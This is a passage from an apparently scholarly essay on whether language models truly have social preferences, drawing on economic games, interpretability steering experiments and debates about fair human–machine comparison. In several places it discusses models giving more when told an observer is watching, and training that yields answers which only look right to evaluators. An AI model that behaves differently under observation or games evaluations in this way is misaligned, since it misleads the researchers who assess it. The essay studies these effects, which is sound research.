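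One common precaution is to hide the name of the game. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompts never mention prisoners or the name "Prisoner's Dilemma". This is weak protection, because a model may recognise the game from its payoffs. But a model that recognises a game won't necessarily copy its results. Bin Tareaf asked the models in a separate session whether they could name the experiments, and their answers didn't predict how they played.

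A better method is to change the payoffs so that repeating the published result no longer makes sense. In Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing. A responder who only wants points should now reject anything below 40, while one who copies people's usual behaviour would reject only offers below about a third of the points. Bin Tareaf showed each model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, so that the models could be compared.

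Only one of the twelve models, a small reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, set its threshold where a player who only wants points should. Two others raised their thresholds part of the way, and two lowered them. Three had no threshold in the altered game, including one that accepted 10 points when it could have had 40.

Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised threshold. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points, which resembles the human pattern. However, a mildly generous player would do the same. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, accepting 33 costs the responder 7 points and gives the proposer 67, while accepting 30 costs her 10 and gives the proposer 70. Suppose she values the proposer's points at 12 percent of her own:

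accept 33: 0.12 × 67 = 8.04, which is more than the 7 points it costs

accept 30: 0.12 × 70 = 8.4, which is less than the 10 points it costs

She would accept every offer in the ordinary game and so have no threshold, and Bin Tareaf found none for Qwen3-32B there either. If Qwen3-32B had memorised a human threshold, it should have appeared in the ordinary game first, since that is the game the training text describes. Qwen3-32B may still have been copying people, but a test that treats earning the most points as the only sensible response can't distinguish a memory from a social preference.

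Another result is better evidence of memorization. Bin Tareaf altered the ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned a player more, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of the final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, but in the altered game neither a selfish player nor a generous one has any reason to defect. Three of the ten models compared defected in the final round without an incentive.

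Results can also look memorized when they have another cause. In another of Bin Tareaf's experiments, 24 agents met in pairs and tried to settle on one name from a list of ten. With five of the models, the agents agreed from the first meeting because they had all seen the list in the same order and picked the first name. Bin Tareaf had initially concluded that they were reproducing a published experiment. When each agent got its own shuffled list, agents using the same five models still reached agreement, but after 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50, the fewest the test could register.

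The order of the options mattered in the prisoner's dilemma too. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions in the prompt, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Unlike the name "Community Game", the order gives a player no information about the partner. However, changes of this kind produced significant shifts in only 8 of 71 comparisons.

### The gaming problem

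In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) describes a more general difficulty that he calls the gaming problem. Scientists accept certain behaviours as evidence of sentience, roughly the capacity to feel. Any list of these behaviours is only a small sample of what a sentient being does. A system with information about the list can reproduce the sample without being sentient, even if it has no intention to deceive.

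Birch compares this to greenwashing. While managing a small charity's finances, he looked for investment funds that avoided fossil fuels. Some funds that used a list of criteria to exclude the worst companies still had multinational oil companies among their top holdings, because those companies had learned to meet the criteria. Birch adds that a perfect score can be a bad sign, since an honest company probably wouldn't meet every criterion on an imperfect list.

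In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch says that nobody has to worry about whether a mouse knows what humans find persuasive. Researchers can therefore look for many different signs of sentience in an animal, and each one adds support. More signs help much less with a language model, because the same body of text may have supplied them all. Similarly, if a model matches people in five classic economic games, the matches may all have one source and so may not be five separate pieces of evidence.

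Keeping the relevant material out of the training data would help in principle. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) argues that a system's descriptions of consciousness are much weaker evidence if its training included such descriptions. But according to *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), a model that has never read about consciousness probably won't understand the questions, while one that has may give answers that prove nothing. This dilemma is less severe for social preferences. To play a dictator game, a model needs to know what money, giving and other people are, but not how people played in earlier experiments.

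Gaming is also a somewhat different problem when the property is a disposition. Someone can wince without being in pain, because pain is more than a way of behaving, but a disposition to give weight to what others receive consists largely of how someone chooses across many situations. An oil company that sold all its oil fields just to get a better rating would still have left the oil business. Similarly, a model that kept making real sacrifices for others across many situations would have a social preference in the dispositional sense, even if training for approval had produced it. A few classic games cover too few situations to establish this. In the causal sense, where a preference is a state inside the agent, the worry about gaming remains however many choices researchers observe.

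### People learn fairness too

A good reply to the suspicion about training is that people also learn fairness from others. Parents tell their children to share, and children copy what they see others do. As Bin Tareaf notes, most of the standard human figures from games come from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, and cross-cultural studies have found substantial differences, most clearly in ultimatum offers and rejections. We would expect such differences if people learn their standards of fairness from those around them, although income or unfamiliarity with experiments could also explain some of them.

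People learn many of their preferences, including much of their generosity, by imitation and instruction. If learning a preference this way disqualified it, these human preferences wouldn't count either, so a model's preference shouldn't be disqualified just because the model learned it from people.

Even if this reply is right, the dictator game may be weaker evidence about a model than about a student. A student who shares money in the game has usually learned to share things like food, toys and bills, and is applying that habit to a game she has never seen, so her choice is some evidence of how she behaves outside it. A model may have learned the answer from descriptions of the dictator game itself, in which case its choice may be no evidence of how it would act anywhere else.

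People can have the same problem. An economist who has taught the ultimatum game for twenty years would be a poor subject for it, and Blanco and colleagues had no economists among their players. The remedy for both people and models is to have them play a game whose usual results they can't have read.

### Games that nobody has described

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tried to predict how people would play unfamiliar games. They illustrate the difficulty with a dictator game in which people give between $6 and $9 out of $20. A model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 will match these people very well, but the instruction makes no sense if there is only $5 to divide. A model told to be "self-interested but fair" may match them equally well, and can also play the $5 version or a public goods game. Testing both instructions on a new game will show which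 is better, while collecting more data from the $20 game won't.

Manning and Horton's main experiment began with the 11–20 game. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is safe, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The researchers wrote prompts that describe different depths of this reasoning, and found a mixture of them that made GPT-4o's answers resemble published human ones. They then checked the mixture on variants of the game. Prompts that assigned historical figures or personality types sometimes produced answers that matched human ones in one variant but not in others.

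Manning and Horton then defined 883,320 new games by varying the rules, including the range of choices, the bonus and the way players receive money. They drew 1,500 of these at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, GPT-4o with the reasoning prompts assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o without the prompts, and 1.38 times as much as the standard game-theoretic prediction. Memorised results can't explain this, because the vast majority of the games had surely never appeared in any training text.

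So a language model can help predict what people will do in situations that aren't in its training data. But the experiment doesn't measure GPT-4o's own preferences. The prompts included instructions on how to reason, and GPT-4o predicted people less well without them. A model can also predict how someone with a given preference would act without having that preference. And the original 11–20 game is mostly about guessing what the other player will do. A player who asks for 17 instead of 20 is usually trying to win the bonus, not being generous.

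The experiment is relevant to a model's own dispositions in one respect, because it shows that GPT-4o can follow a short description of how to reason when playing games with new rules. If a model had a social preference of its own, we would expect it to be able to apply that preference to new games too, so unfamiliar rules alone would be a poor explanation for a failure to do so.

The way researchers get answers from a model can widen the gap between its simulation of people and its own dispositions. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B play 121 games in which two players choose whether to cooperate. When the model answered directly, its cooperation looked almost random. The researchers then guided it through the reasoning step by step and used a second model to filter its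 answers for errors in logic. With these changes, its cooperation rates correlated with people's at 0.89 across the games. The simulation is impressive, but it is hard to say whether the filtered answers or the direct ones are the model's own choices.

Even for simulation, a new version of a familiar game is an easier test than a new type of game. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models short profiles based on how people had behaved in earlier experiments. To limit the risk of memorised results, they used human data that became public after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The best profiles improved predictions when the rules changed within one type of game, such as public goods games. When the researchers used profiles from one type of game to predict behaviour in another, the results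 were uneven, and some predictions were worse than with no profile.

To study a model's own preferences, researchers could keep Manning and Horton's random sampling of new games but leave out the instructions about how to reason. Suppose a model controls ten switches. Turning one on costs the model $1 and pays another player the amount printed next to it. If the model values the other player's dollar half as much as its own, it should turn on every switch that pays more than $2, whether there are three of them or eight. If it has only learned that "half" is a good answer in games about sharing, it will turn on five in both cases.

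A model can't have memorised the answer to a new game, but it could still have learned that generosity earns approval, and apply that to switches as readily as to dictator games. Researchers can look for this by varying whether anyone seems to be watching. Mei and colleagues found that chatbots became significantly more generous when the prompt said that a third party would observe their choices. People care about being watched too, so this doesn't show that the chatbots have no social preference. But the extra generosity may be a response to the observer, so what a model gives when it has no reason to expect an observer is better evidence of concern for the recipient.

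## Changing the model from the inside

A model's gift could come from a habit of giving approved answers, even in a new game with no sign of an observer. Anyone with a model's weights can look for the cause more directly by changing its internal state and checking whether its choices change. Zhang and colleagues did this with Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### From two words to a vector

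A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and revises the list in stages called layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. These numbers are hard to interpret directly, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Because only a few features are active at a time, many features correspond to something recognisable. One feature in this experiment makes the words "split" and "50" more likely, and another makes "zero" more likely.

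The experiment had five steps:

1. Ask the model to divide $100 under two prompts that differ in one word, "You are a generous decision maker" and "You are a selfish decision maker".
2. Find the features that best account for the difference between the two internal states. Zhang and colleagues kept only features that pointed the same way in eight more pairs of prompts, with other sums and with synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They then took the top 2,048 of about 8.4 million.
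3. Run one prompt again, but replace the activity of chosen features with the values recorded under the other prompt. This is activation patching. It shows whether the features affect the choice, because the prompt and the weights stay the same.
4. Combine the differences into a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the model's internal state under any prompt.
5. Add the vector while the model plays other games without a persona.

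For each layer, the last two steps amount to this:

new state = old state + α × sum of [(activity when generous − activity when selfish) × feature's direction]

If a feature's activity is 5 under the generous prompt and 2 under the selfish one, it contributes 3 times its direction to the vector. Setting α to 1 pushes the model towards the generous state, and −1 pushes it towards the selfish one. (This α has nothing to do with envy.)

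The model gave 46.4 percent with no persona, 49.1 percent when told it was generous and 22.1 percent when told it was selfish. Zhang and colleagues then patched the features in groups. One group had 328 features that were relatively more active on maths and reasoning problems, and another had 327 that were relatively more active on simpler judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Under the generous prompt, setting the 328 reasoning features to the values they had under the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the personas. Patching the other 327 lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching a random set of the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6.

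The vector, which combines both groups, also worked in other games. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent with α at 1 and 2.8 percent with α at −1. The same pattern held for contributions to a public good, offers in the ultimatum game, and gifts in dictator games where the recipient got either a quarter of what the dictator gave up or four times as much.

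These results come from a single internal change that altered the model's choices in all of the games, rather than from a correlation between games. This is good evidence that giving across these games has a shared internal cause, at least when someone intervenes on it. It counts against the idea that the model stores a separate, unrelated answer for each game.

### A generous character or a larger number

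The vector comes from the words "generous" and "selfish", so the shared cause may be playing a generous or selfish character rather than concern for the other player. Personas carried over from one dilemma to another in Abels and colleagues' experiment, and we would expect an internal copy of a persona to do the same. A novelist may know how a miser would behave in many situations, but this tells us little about how the novelist treats people.

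The persona results also suggest that much of the contrast between the generous and selfish personas comes from the selfish one. Giving was only 2.7 points higher under the generous prompt than with no persona, but 24.3 points lower under the selfish prompt. The generous prompt may have changed the model's internal state more than it changed the gifts, because the model already split close to evenly without a persona.

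Alternatively, the vector may partly just raise or lower numbers. In all nine pairs of prompts, the model had to write the amount the other player would get, so a more generous answer was always a larger number. Patching features linked to words such as "zero", "half" and "50" greatly changed how much the model gave, while patching features linked to emotions had little effect.

Zhang and colleagues used three short puzzles to check whether steering affects numbers in general. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the task is to find the ball's price. Steering barely changed the answers, so the vector doesn't simply shift every number the model writes. But each puzzle has a single correct answer, and the model may have given its answer there a much higher probability than it gave any one way of dividing $100. Suppose steering raises the score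 of one answer by 2 relative to another. The probability of the favoured answer then rises from 50 to 88 percent if the two were tied, but only from 0.7 to 4.7 percent if it started 5 points behind.

A better check would be to ask the model how many dollars it *keeps*. Steering towards selfishness should then push the answer towards 100, whereas a vector that favours small numbers would push it towards zero.

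The ultimatum game gives another reason to doubt that the vector represents concern for the other player. Positive steering raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder. Rejecting $20 out of $100 costs the responder $20 and the proposer $80, so a responder who cares more about the proposer should accept lower offers. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) told a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to be altruistic, and it did accept lower offers, going as low as 10 tokens out of 100, compared with about 30 when it had no persona. Either a rule in favour of even splits or a push towards larger numbers would explain why Zhang and colleagues' vector raised both gifts and minimum offers.

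### Does the model use these features on its own?

A feature can change a model's choices when researchers boost it, yet have no effect on the choices the model makes by itself. Similarly, if wine makes a man leave bigger tips, that doesn't mean wine explains his usual tips.

When Fan and colleagues boosted a feature for altruism in Llama-3.3-70B, it became the most active feature. Without steering, it wasn't among the ten most active, and the top three were about payoffs in social situations, cooperation and competition in game theory, and the language of offers and counteroffers. The altruism feature could still have affected the model's choices without being among the most active. To find out, researchers would have to switch it off when the model has no persona and see whether the model's choices change. Zhang and colleagues' negative steering is a different test, because it pushes the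 model towards the selfish state rather than only removing whatever concern for others was there.

Fan and colleagues also found a direction without using persona words. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to distinguish the offers the model accepted from those it rejected. Adding the probe's direction to the internal state moved the lowest offer the model accepted to different values between 30 and 60 tokens. But the model mostly accepts large offers and rejects small ones, so the probe may have learned only to detect offer size. Fan and colleagues also count acceptance as altruistic, although a completely selfish responder accepts any positive offer.

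### Steering with a gender vector

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) steered dictator-game choices in the same small Llama model without using words for generosity. The prompts randomly varied the dictator's gender and age, whether the instructions allowed taking money as well as giving it, and whether the dictator would later meet the recipient. To get a vector for gender, Ma subtracted the model's average internal state with a male persona from its average with a female one. Ma then removed any overlap with the other variables and kept only the part that pointed towards giving half the money and away from giving nothing.

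Ma added this vector at each of 31 layers and 61 strengths, some positive and some negative, and ran 1,000 games with each of the 1,891 combinations. The female persona had a significant effect on giving in 320 combinations, and increased it in 315 of those. The vector's strength had almost no correlation with the persona's effect. If the vector had worked as intended, positive strengths would have increased the effect, and negative ones would have weakened or reversed it.

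Ma suggests that this reflects complex interactions inside the model. A simpler explanation is that adding the vector did little or nothing. Before any steering, Ma estimated that the female persona raised the log-odds of giving by 0.21, which wasn't statistically significant. Suppose the true effect is 0.18 and steering never changes it. With about 615 usable games per combination, about 17 percent of the estimates would be significant by chance, nearly all of them positive, which is close to the 16.9 percent that Ma found.

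These results are therefore weak evidence that researchers can control a model's giving this way. They don't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who used many layers at once and a contrast that had a much larger effect on giving.

### Brain stimulation and human giving

Researchers have also tried to change people's social choices from the inside, though with much cruder tools. In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006) used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region at the front of the brain while people responded to ultimatum offers. Biello reports in *Scientific American* that almost 45 percent of the men stimulated on the right side accepted the most unfair offers, compared with about 15 percent of those stimulated on the left and about 9 percent of those who weren't stimulated. The people who accepted still judged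 the offers very unfair. Knoch and colleagues conclude that the right-hand region helps people act on their sense of fairness when they could make money by ignoring it.

Later experiments made that interpretation less certain. Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing Social Norm Compliance with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation*, applied weak electrical currents to the same general area. Increasing its activity made people share more when the other player could punish them, but less when sharing was voluntary. If the region simply produced generosity, people would have shared more in both cases.

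Gross, Emmerling and colleagues (2018) measured generosity and rule-following separately in *Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*. Participants divided small sums however they liked in one task, and in another they had to follow an arbitrary rule about which of two coloured boxes to put a ball in. Following the rule sometimes lost money for them or for someone else. People who received a current that dampened activity in the right prefrontal region divided money more selfishly than those who received one that increased it, but they also followed costly rules more often, 52 percent of the time against 32 percent. These figures leave out people who always followed the rule, and neither group differed significantly in rule-following from people who received a fake current. Judgements of fairness again stayed the same.

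So an experimenter can change how much people give by changing how they weigh rules against their own goals. The persona vector raises a similar worry. Both interventions clearly change giving, but we can't tell from that change alone what either one acted on.

The best human evidence for a change in concern itself comes from Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*. In an earlier study, they found that people whose frontal and parietal brain regions were more closely synchronised made more altruistic choices. They then used alternating currents to synchronise these regions in 44 people, who repeatedly chose between two divisions of money. People chose the more generous division 16 percent of the time with this stimulation, 15 percent with fake stimulation and 14 percent with a current at another frequency.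 The fitted weight on the other person's payoff rose from 0.13 to 0.15, and a model in which stimulation instead changed the noise in people's choices fitted less well. These effects are much smaller than those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and the evidence for the increase in generous choices is only moderately strong.

### Is it fair to ask for internal evidence?

Economists credited people with social preferences long before these experiments. Fehr and Schmidt published their formula seven years before Knoch and colleagues disrupted activity in people's prefrontal cortex. Nobody stopped crediting people with social preferences when Gross and colleagues found that the region might do something else. None of these studies identifies a brain state that accounts for one person's generosity across several games, so it would be a double standard to refuse to credit a model with social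 preferences until researchers find such a state inside it.

Using internal evidence is fair, though, when choices can't settle a doubt. Because of the gaming problem, more choices in familiar games may not show whether a model has only learned the expected answers. That doubt rarely arises with an ordinary human participant, so a brain scan wouldn't resolve much. Researchers also have much better access to a model's internal state than to a person's.

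The evidence must also be able to count in the model's favour, because choices that look contradictory might turn out to have one stable concern behind them, as a person's can. Failing to find such a concern shouldn't count for much, since features from a sparse autoencoder may capture only part of what produces a choice. If a company keeps its model's weights private, outside researchers can't run the test, and the missing result isn't evidence about the model either way.

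### A result that would tell the explanations apart

The most useful result would be a set of features, found without using persona words, that explains both the model's consistent and inconsistent choices in unfamiliar games.

To find such features, researchers need to compare prompts that differ in who benefits. They could use the game in which each switch costs the model $1 and pays another player a printed amount. In half of the prompts a real person gets the money, and in the other half the experimenter deletes it. The researchers would look for features whose activity rises with the printed amount only when someone receives it. To rule out features for the word "delete" or for large numbers, they would also vary the wording and make the generous answer a large number in some prompts and a small one in others.

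They would then fix the list of features and move to different kinds of unfamiliar games, including some in which the model gives a lot and some in which it gives almost nothing. Suppose the model shows the split that Abels and colleagues found, and values a passive recipient's money but not a partner's. If one concern that depends on the situation explains this, three things should happen:

- The features should be active with passive recipients and much less active with partners.
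- Switching them off should reduce gifts to passive recipients, without changing how much the model gives when nobody benefits or how well it understands the rules.
- Raising them with partners to the level they normally reach with passive recipients should make the model contribute about as much as its weight on a passive recipient's money predicts.

If the model has instead learned a separate answer for each kind of game, the features' activity shouldn't predict where it gives, and switching them off should make little difference.

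A model that has learned to seek approval could still pass the test, so researchers would have to repeat it with and without a hint that someone is watching. If the features are active only when the prompt mentions an observer, they more likely represent approval than concern for the recipient.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is very different from this test. Their model was small and old, and had to answer with a number immediately, whereas many current models reason at length first. Their method could still cover much of the test, since the main change would be to replace "generous" and "selfish" with a difference in who gets the money.

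## Which standard is fair

Until researchers run a test like that, the evidence for or against a model's social preferences comes mainly from its choices in games, and how much those choices prove depends on which of the three standards we apply. The main arguments for the human benchmark come from philosophers and psychologists who compare people, animals and machines and have seen such comparisons go wrong.

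### An inflated picture of people

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against anthropofabulation, the bias of defining an ability by the way humans show it while exaggerating how well humans do. Researchers have compared children sitting in a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers behind Plexiglas, without accounting for the difference in setting. Critics of AI similarly say that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Buckner would count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples rather than one, because every new angle can be a separate example and the brain replays its memories during sleep.

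The idea that a kind person is kind in every game exaggerates how consistent human social preferences are. Few players in Blanco and colleagues' experiment were that consistent, so expecting it of a model means holding the model to a standard that most people don't meet.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine widely used AI benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgement, each with one official answer. People agreed with the official answer only 69.7 percent of the time on average. When they had to say whether a remark was supportive, they agreed with it 45 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model that answered as people do would be marked wrong on about three questions in ten.

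Buckner limits the argument to systems that recognise images or play games like Go, and deliberately leaves language for separate treatment. This matters here because language models, unlike image classifiers, can learn from papers that report how people did on the test.

### Performance and competence

Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Someone who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know about gravity and may just have poor control of their hands.

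A fair comparison can require different tasks for different subjects. Psychologists who study rewards give rodents water or cocaine, children stickers, and adults money, because a rodent has no use for dollars. A dictator game for imaginary dollars may be a poor test of a language model for the same reason.

Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might have failed to speak only because they lack the vocal tract for it, so researchers raised one with people who taught it sign language. It learned some words but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

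In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers usually apply this distinction to language models in only one direction, doubting that a model's successes show competence but accepting its failures as evidence that it lacks competence. A model can have a competence and still fail because the task makes an extra demand, the model does too little computation before answering, or two things it has learned interfere with each other. As an example of interference, they describe a small network that had found a general method for a type of addition but still made errors because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. A public goods game could produce the same conflict in a model that gives weight to its partner's payoff but has also learned the textbook answer of contributing nothing.

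However, one success may be enough to show competence, while a preference shows in what someone does when nothing stops them. A good cook who orders takeaway every night can cook, but apparently prefers not to. The models that Abels and colleagues tested gave weight to a partner when a persona told them to, so inability doesn't explain why they gave so little without a persona. An obstacle can excuse a model that misread the rules or lost track of the sums, but it is a poor excuse for one that understood the game, could have shared, and kept the money. If the textbook answer was what stopped a model from sharing, the model should share more when the game is too unfamiliar to have one.

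Millière and Rathkopf also object to assuming that a model lacks an ability because it doesn't do the task the way humans do. A model can add if its method works for any sum, however strange the method is, but not if it only looks up memorised sums, because then it fails on new ones. By the same reasoning, a model's concern for others wouldn't have to resemble human sympathy, as long as it guided the model's choices in new situations.

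### A clock that shows the right time

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) argue in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* that a task which reveals an ability in people may not reveal it in a model. They compare calling a model human-like after one good result to concluding that a clock works because it shows the right time. They are equally cautious about failures, since doing badly on one task doesn't mean a model will do badly on all of them.

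Leivada and colleagues also object to scoring models and people differently. They had asked people and three older OpenAI models whether single sentences were grammatical, and the models did worse. Another group checked which of two sentences each model gave the higher probability, and reported nearly perfect scores. When Leivada and colleagues used the same probabilities to sort single sentences, even the best cut-off sorted only about 60 percent correctly. Millière and Rathkopf favour the probability method because, they argue, asking a model for an explicit verdict adds a demand unrelated to grammar. Both sides want a fair comparison, but they disagree about what has to be the same for models and people.

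A stopped clock with an ordinary dial is right to the minute twice a day, or one minute in 720. If you glance at a clock at a random moment and it shows the right time, that is very good evidence that it works. But if someone sets the hands just before every visitor arrives, a stopped clock will always look right to visitors, and a correct reading is no evidence that it works. People who want a stricter standard for language models suspect that training has similarly prepared them to give answers that look right, which would make those answers weak evidence about the models' preferences.

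Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) make a related argument about consciousness in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They argue that we should by default consider aliens that behave in sophisticated ways conscious, but that this default doesn't apply to something designed to mimic the superficial features we associate with consciousness. *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024) describes a mimic as having a superficial feature designed or selected to resemble a superficial feature of something else. A model's fair split could fit this description, because pretraining teaches the model to continue human text. If it does, we need other evidence to conclude that the model has the preference, but losing the default isn't evidence that the preference is absent.

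### Equal treatment can require different tests

Probability theory gives a way to apply one rule to people and models:

odds after a result = odds before it × (probability of the result with the preference ÷ probability of the result without it)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. All the probabilities in the table are invented, and the last column assumes a starting probability of 50 percent.

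| Player and game | Human-like result, with the preference | Human-like result, without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a preference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, famous game | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| Model, famous game | 0.6 | 0.55 | about 1.1 | 52% |
| Model, unfamiliar game | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| Model, unfamiliar game that resembles a famous one | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |

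In the first two rows, the person and the model make the same choice and we apply the same rule to both. The choice is still much weaker evidence of a preference in the model, because a model without the preference would often make it too. In the third row, the model can't rely on a learned answer, so its choice is as strong evidence as the person's.

As the fourth row indicates, a new game may still be too similar to material the model has seen. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together an answer from similar material without having seen the exact question.

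Leivada and colleagues want models and people to take identical tests, which are appropriate for finding out whether a model behaves like a person. Equally strong evidence matters more for finding out whether a model has a preference, and getting it may require different tests.

Starting at 50 percent is also an assumption. Economists have concluded that most people have some social preference, so the odds that a random person has one might start at 4 to 1. One human-like result would then raise them to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. Models have no comparable starting figure.

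### When a player fails

The same rule applies to failures. With the numbers in the table, a player who has the preference fails to give the human-like answer in the famous game with probability 0.4. Without the preference, the probability is 0.8 for a person and 0.45 for a model, so the likelihood ratios are 0.5 and about 0.89. A failure lowers the probability of a preference from 50 to 33 percent for the person, but only to 47 percent for the model.

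Anyone who dismisses a model's fair split because training could have produced it should usually give little weight to an unfair split in the same game. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) similarly objects that people treat models' statements about their inner states as testimony when convenient and disregard them otherwise.

Inconsistent choices across two games are weak evidence against a preference if players who have it often choose inconsistently. Suppose 70 percent of players with the preference do so, and 80 percent of players without it. Inconsistent choices then lower the probability that a player has the preference only from 50 to 47 percent. The weak correlations between games suggest that people with the preference often choose inconsistently. Models with the preference could do so less often if they make fewer careless mistakes, and inconsistent choices would then be stronger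 evidence against it.

Some tests are much more informative when a player fails them. One is the control in which the experimenter deletes the gift. Nearly all players who care about the recipient, say 95 percent, should give more when somebody gets the money. Perhaps 60 percent of players who don't care would do the same, because they have learned that it earns approval. If the probability that a player cares starts at 50 percent, passing raises it to only 61 percent, but failing lowers it to 11 percent.

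### The missing numbers

Nobody knows the real values of these probabilities. For people, researchers can roughly estimate how often someone contributes without caring about the other players by having people play with computers, as Burton-Chellew and colleagues did. For models, both columns are unknown, because researchers don't have one set of models known to have social preferences and another known to lack them.

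Researchers could train some models to give weight to other players' payoffs across many kinds of tasks, and train others only to give the usual answers in famous games. The share of each group that passes a new test would be an estimate of the probability that a model of that kind passes it. These estimates would be better than guesses, though they might not hold for models with ordinary training.

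Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe the same problem in the language of psychological measurement. A test is invariant between groups if people with the same amount of a trait give the same spread of answers whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the amount of the trait, and g is the group. The invented numbers for the famous game violate this condition because, among players with no social preference, people give the human-like answer 20 percent of the time and models give it 55 percent of the time.

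Without invariance, the same score can mean different things in people and models. Suppose giving rises linearly with concern for others. As concern goes from 0 to 1, people's giving rises from 10 to 50 percent of their money, while models' giving rises from 45 to 50 percent. A gift of 46 percent then implies a concern of 0.9 in a person and 0.2 in a model.

A model can also produce human-looking averages by giving the same answer to every item. On a five-point personality scale, human averages are often close to the middle, and questionnaires score some items in reverse. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. If there are equally many of each, it averages 3, which looks like a normal person's score.

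Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, but they acknowledge that it is unclear which population of models to calibrate such tests on.

### Objections and replies

The calculation provides the best objection to the human-benchmark standard. If models without a preference often give human-like answers, matching people isn't enough reason to credit a model with a preference, as we do people. Defenders can reply by limiting the standard to only the claim that inconsistency of a kind and size common among people doesn't rule out a preference. The arguments of Buckner, Firestone, and Millière and Rathkopf support this weaker version, since they are mostly about unfair conclusions from failures, but they give little support to the idea that matching people is enough.

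The stricter standard may select for the wrong thing, because training can produce consistency without any concern for others. Suppose 80 percent of players with a social preference would pass a price test without contradicting themselves, compared with 95 percent of players who follow a memorised rule. A perfect score is then slight evidence that a player is following the rule. The standard also has no obvious stopping point. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) objects to sceptics about machine intelligence whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success".

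Supporters can answer both points by asking for more evidence instead of more consistency, and by saying in advance how much is enough. Given the numbers for the famous game, 13 independent human-like results from a model would provide about as much evidence as one from a person. But because of the gaming problem, the model's results may not be independent.

A critic might say that people never had to meet the different-test standard, since economists credited them with social preferences based on ordinary dictator games. But the dictator game was new to many of the people who played it, so giving a model a new game only puts it in the same position. People can play the new games too, which would show how often they pass. This reply applies to new games but not to tests of a model's internals. It also doesn't stop a sceptic from asking for another new game after every success, so researchers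 would have to say beforehand which results would count in the model's favour.

### Why the errors happen

*Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* describes a common exchange in which a "Sneerer" says that language models have contradictory preferences and a "Defender" answers that people do too. The essay argues that both stop before asking the interesting questions, which are what errors a model makes, in what patterns, and why. For example, a model that has learned that A is B often can't produce A when asked what B is, which suggests that it stores knowledge differently from people.

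In games, a person and a model may be equally inconsistent for different reasons. The person may have misunderstood the rules or avoided learning what the other player would get, while the model may have reacted to the order of the options. "People do it too" is a good defence of the model only if people do it for a similar reason, or if the model's reason is as compatible with having a preference as theirs is.

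### Which inconsistencies are reasonable?

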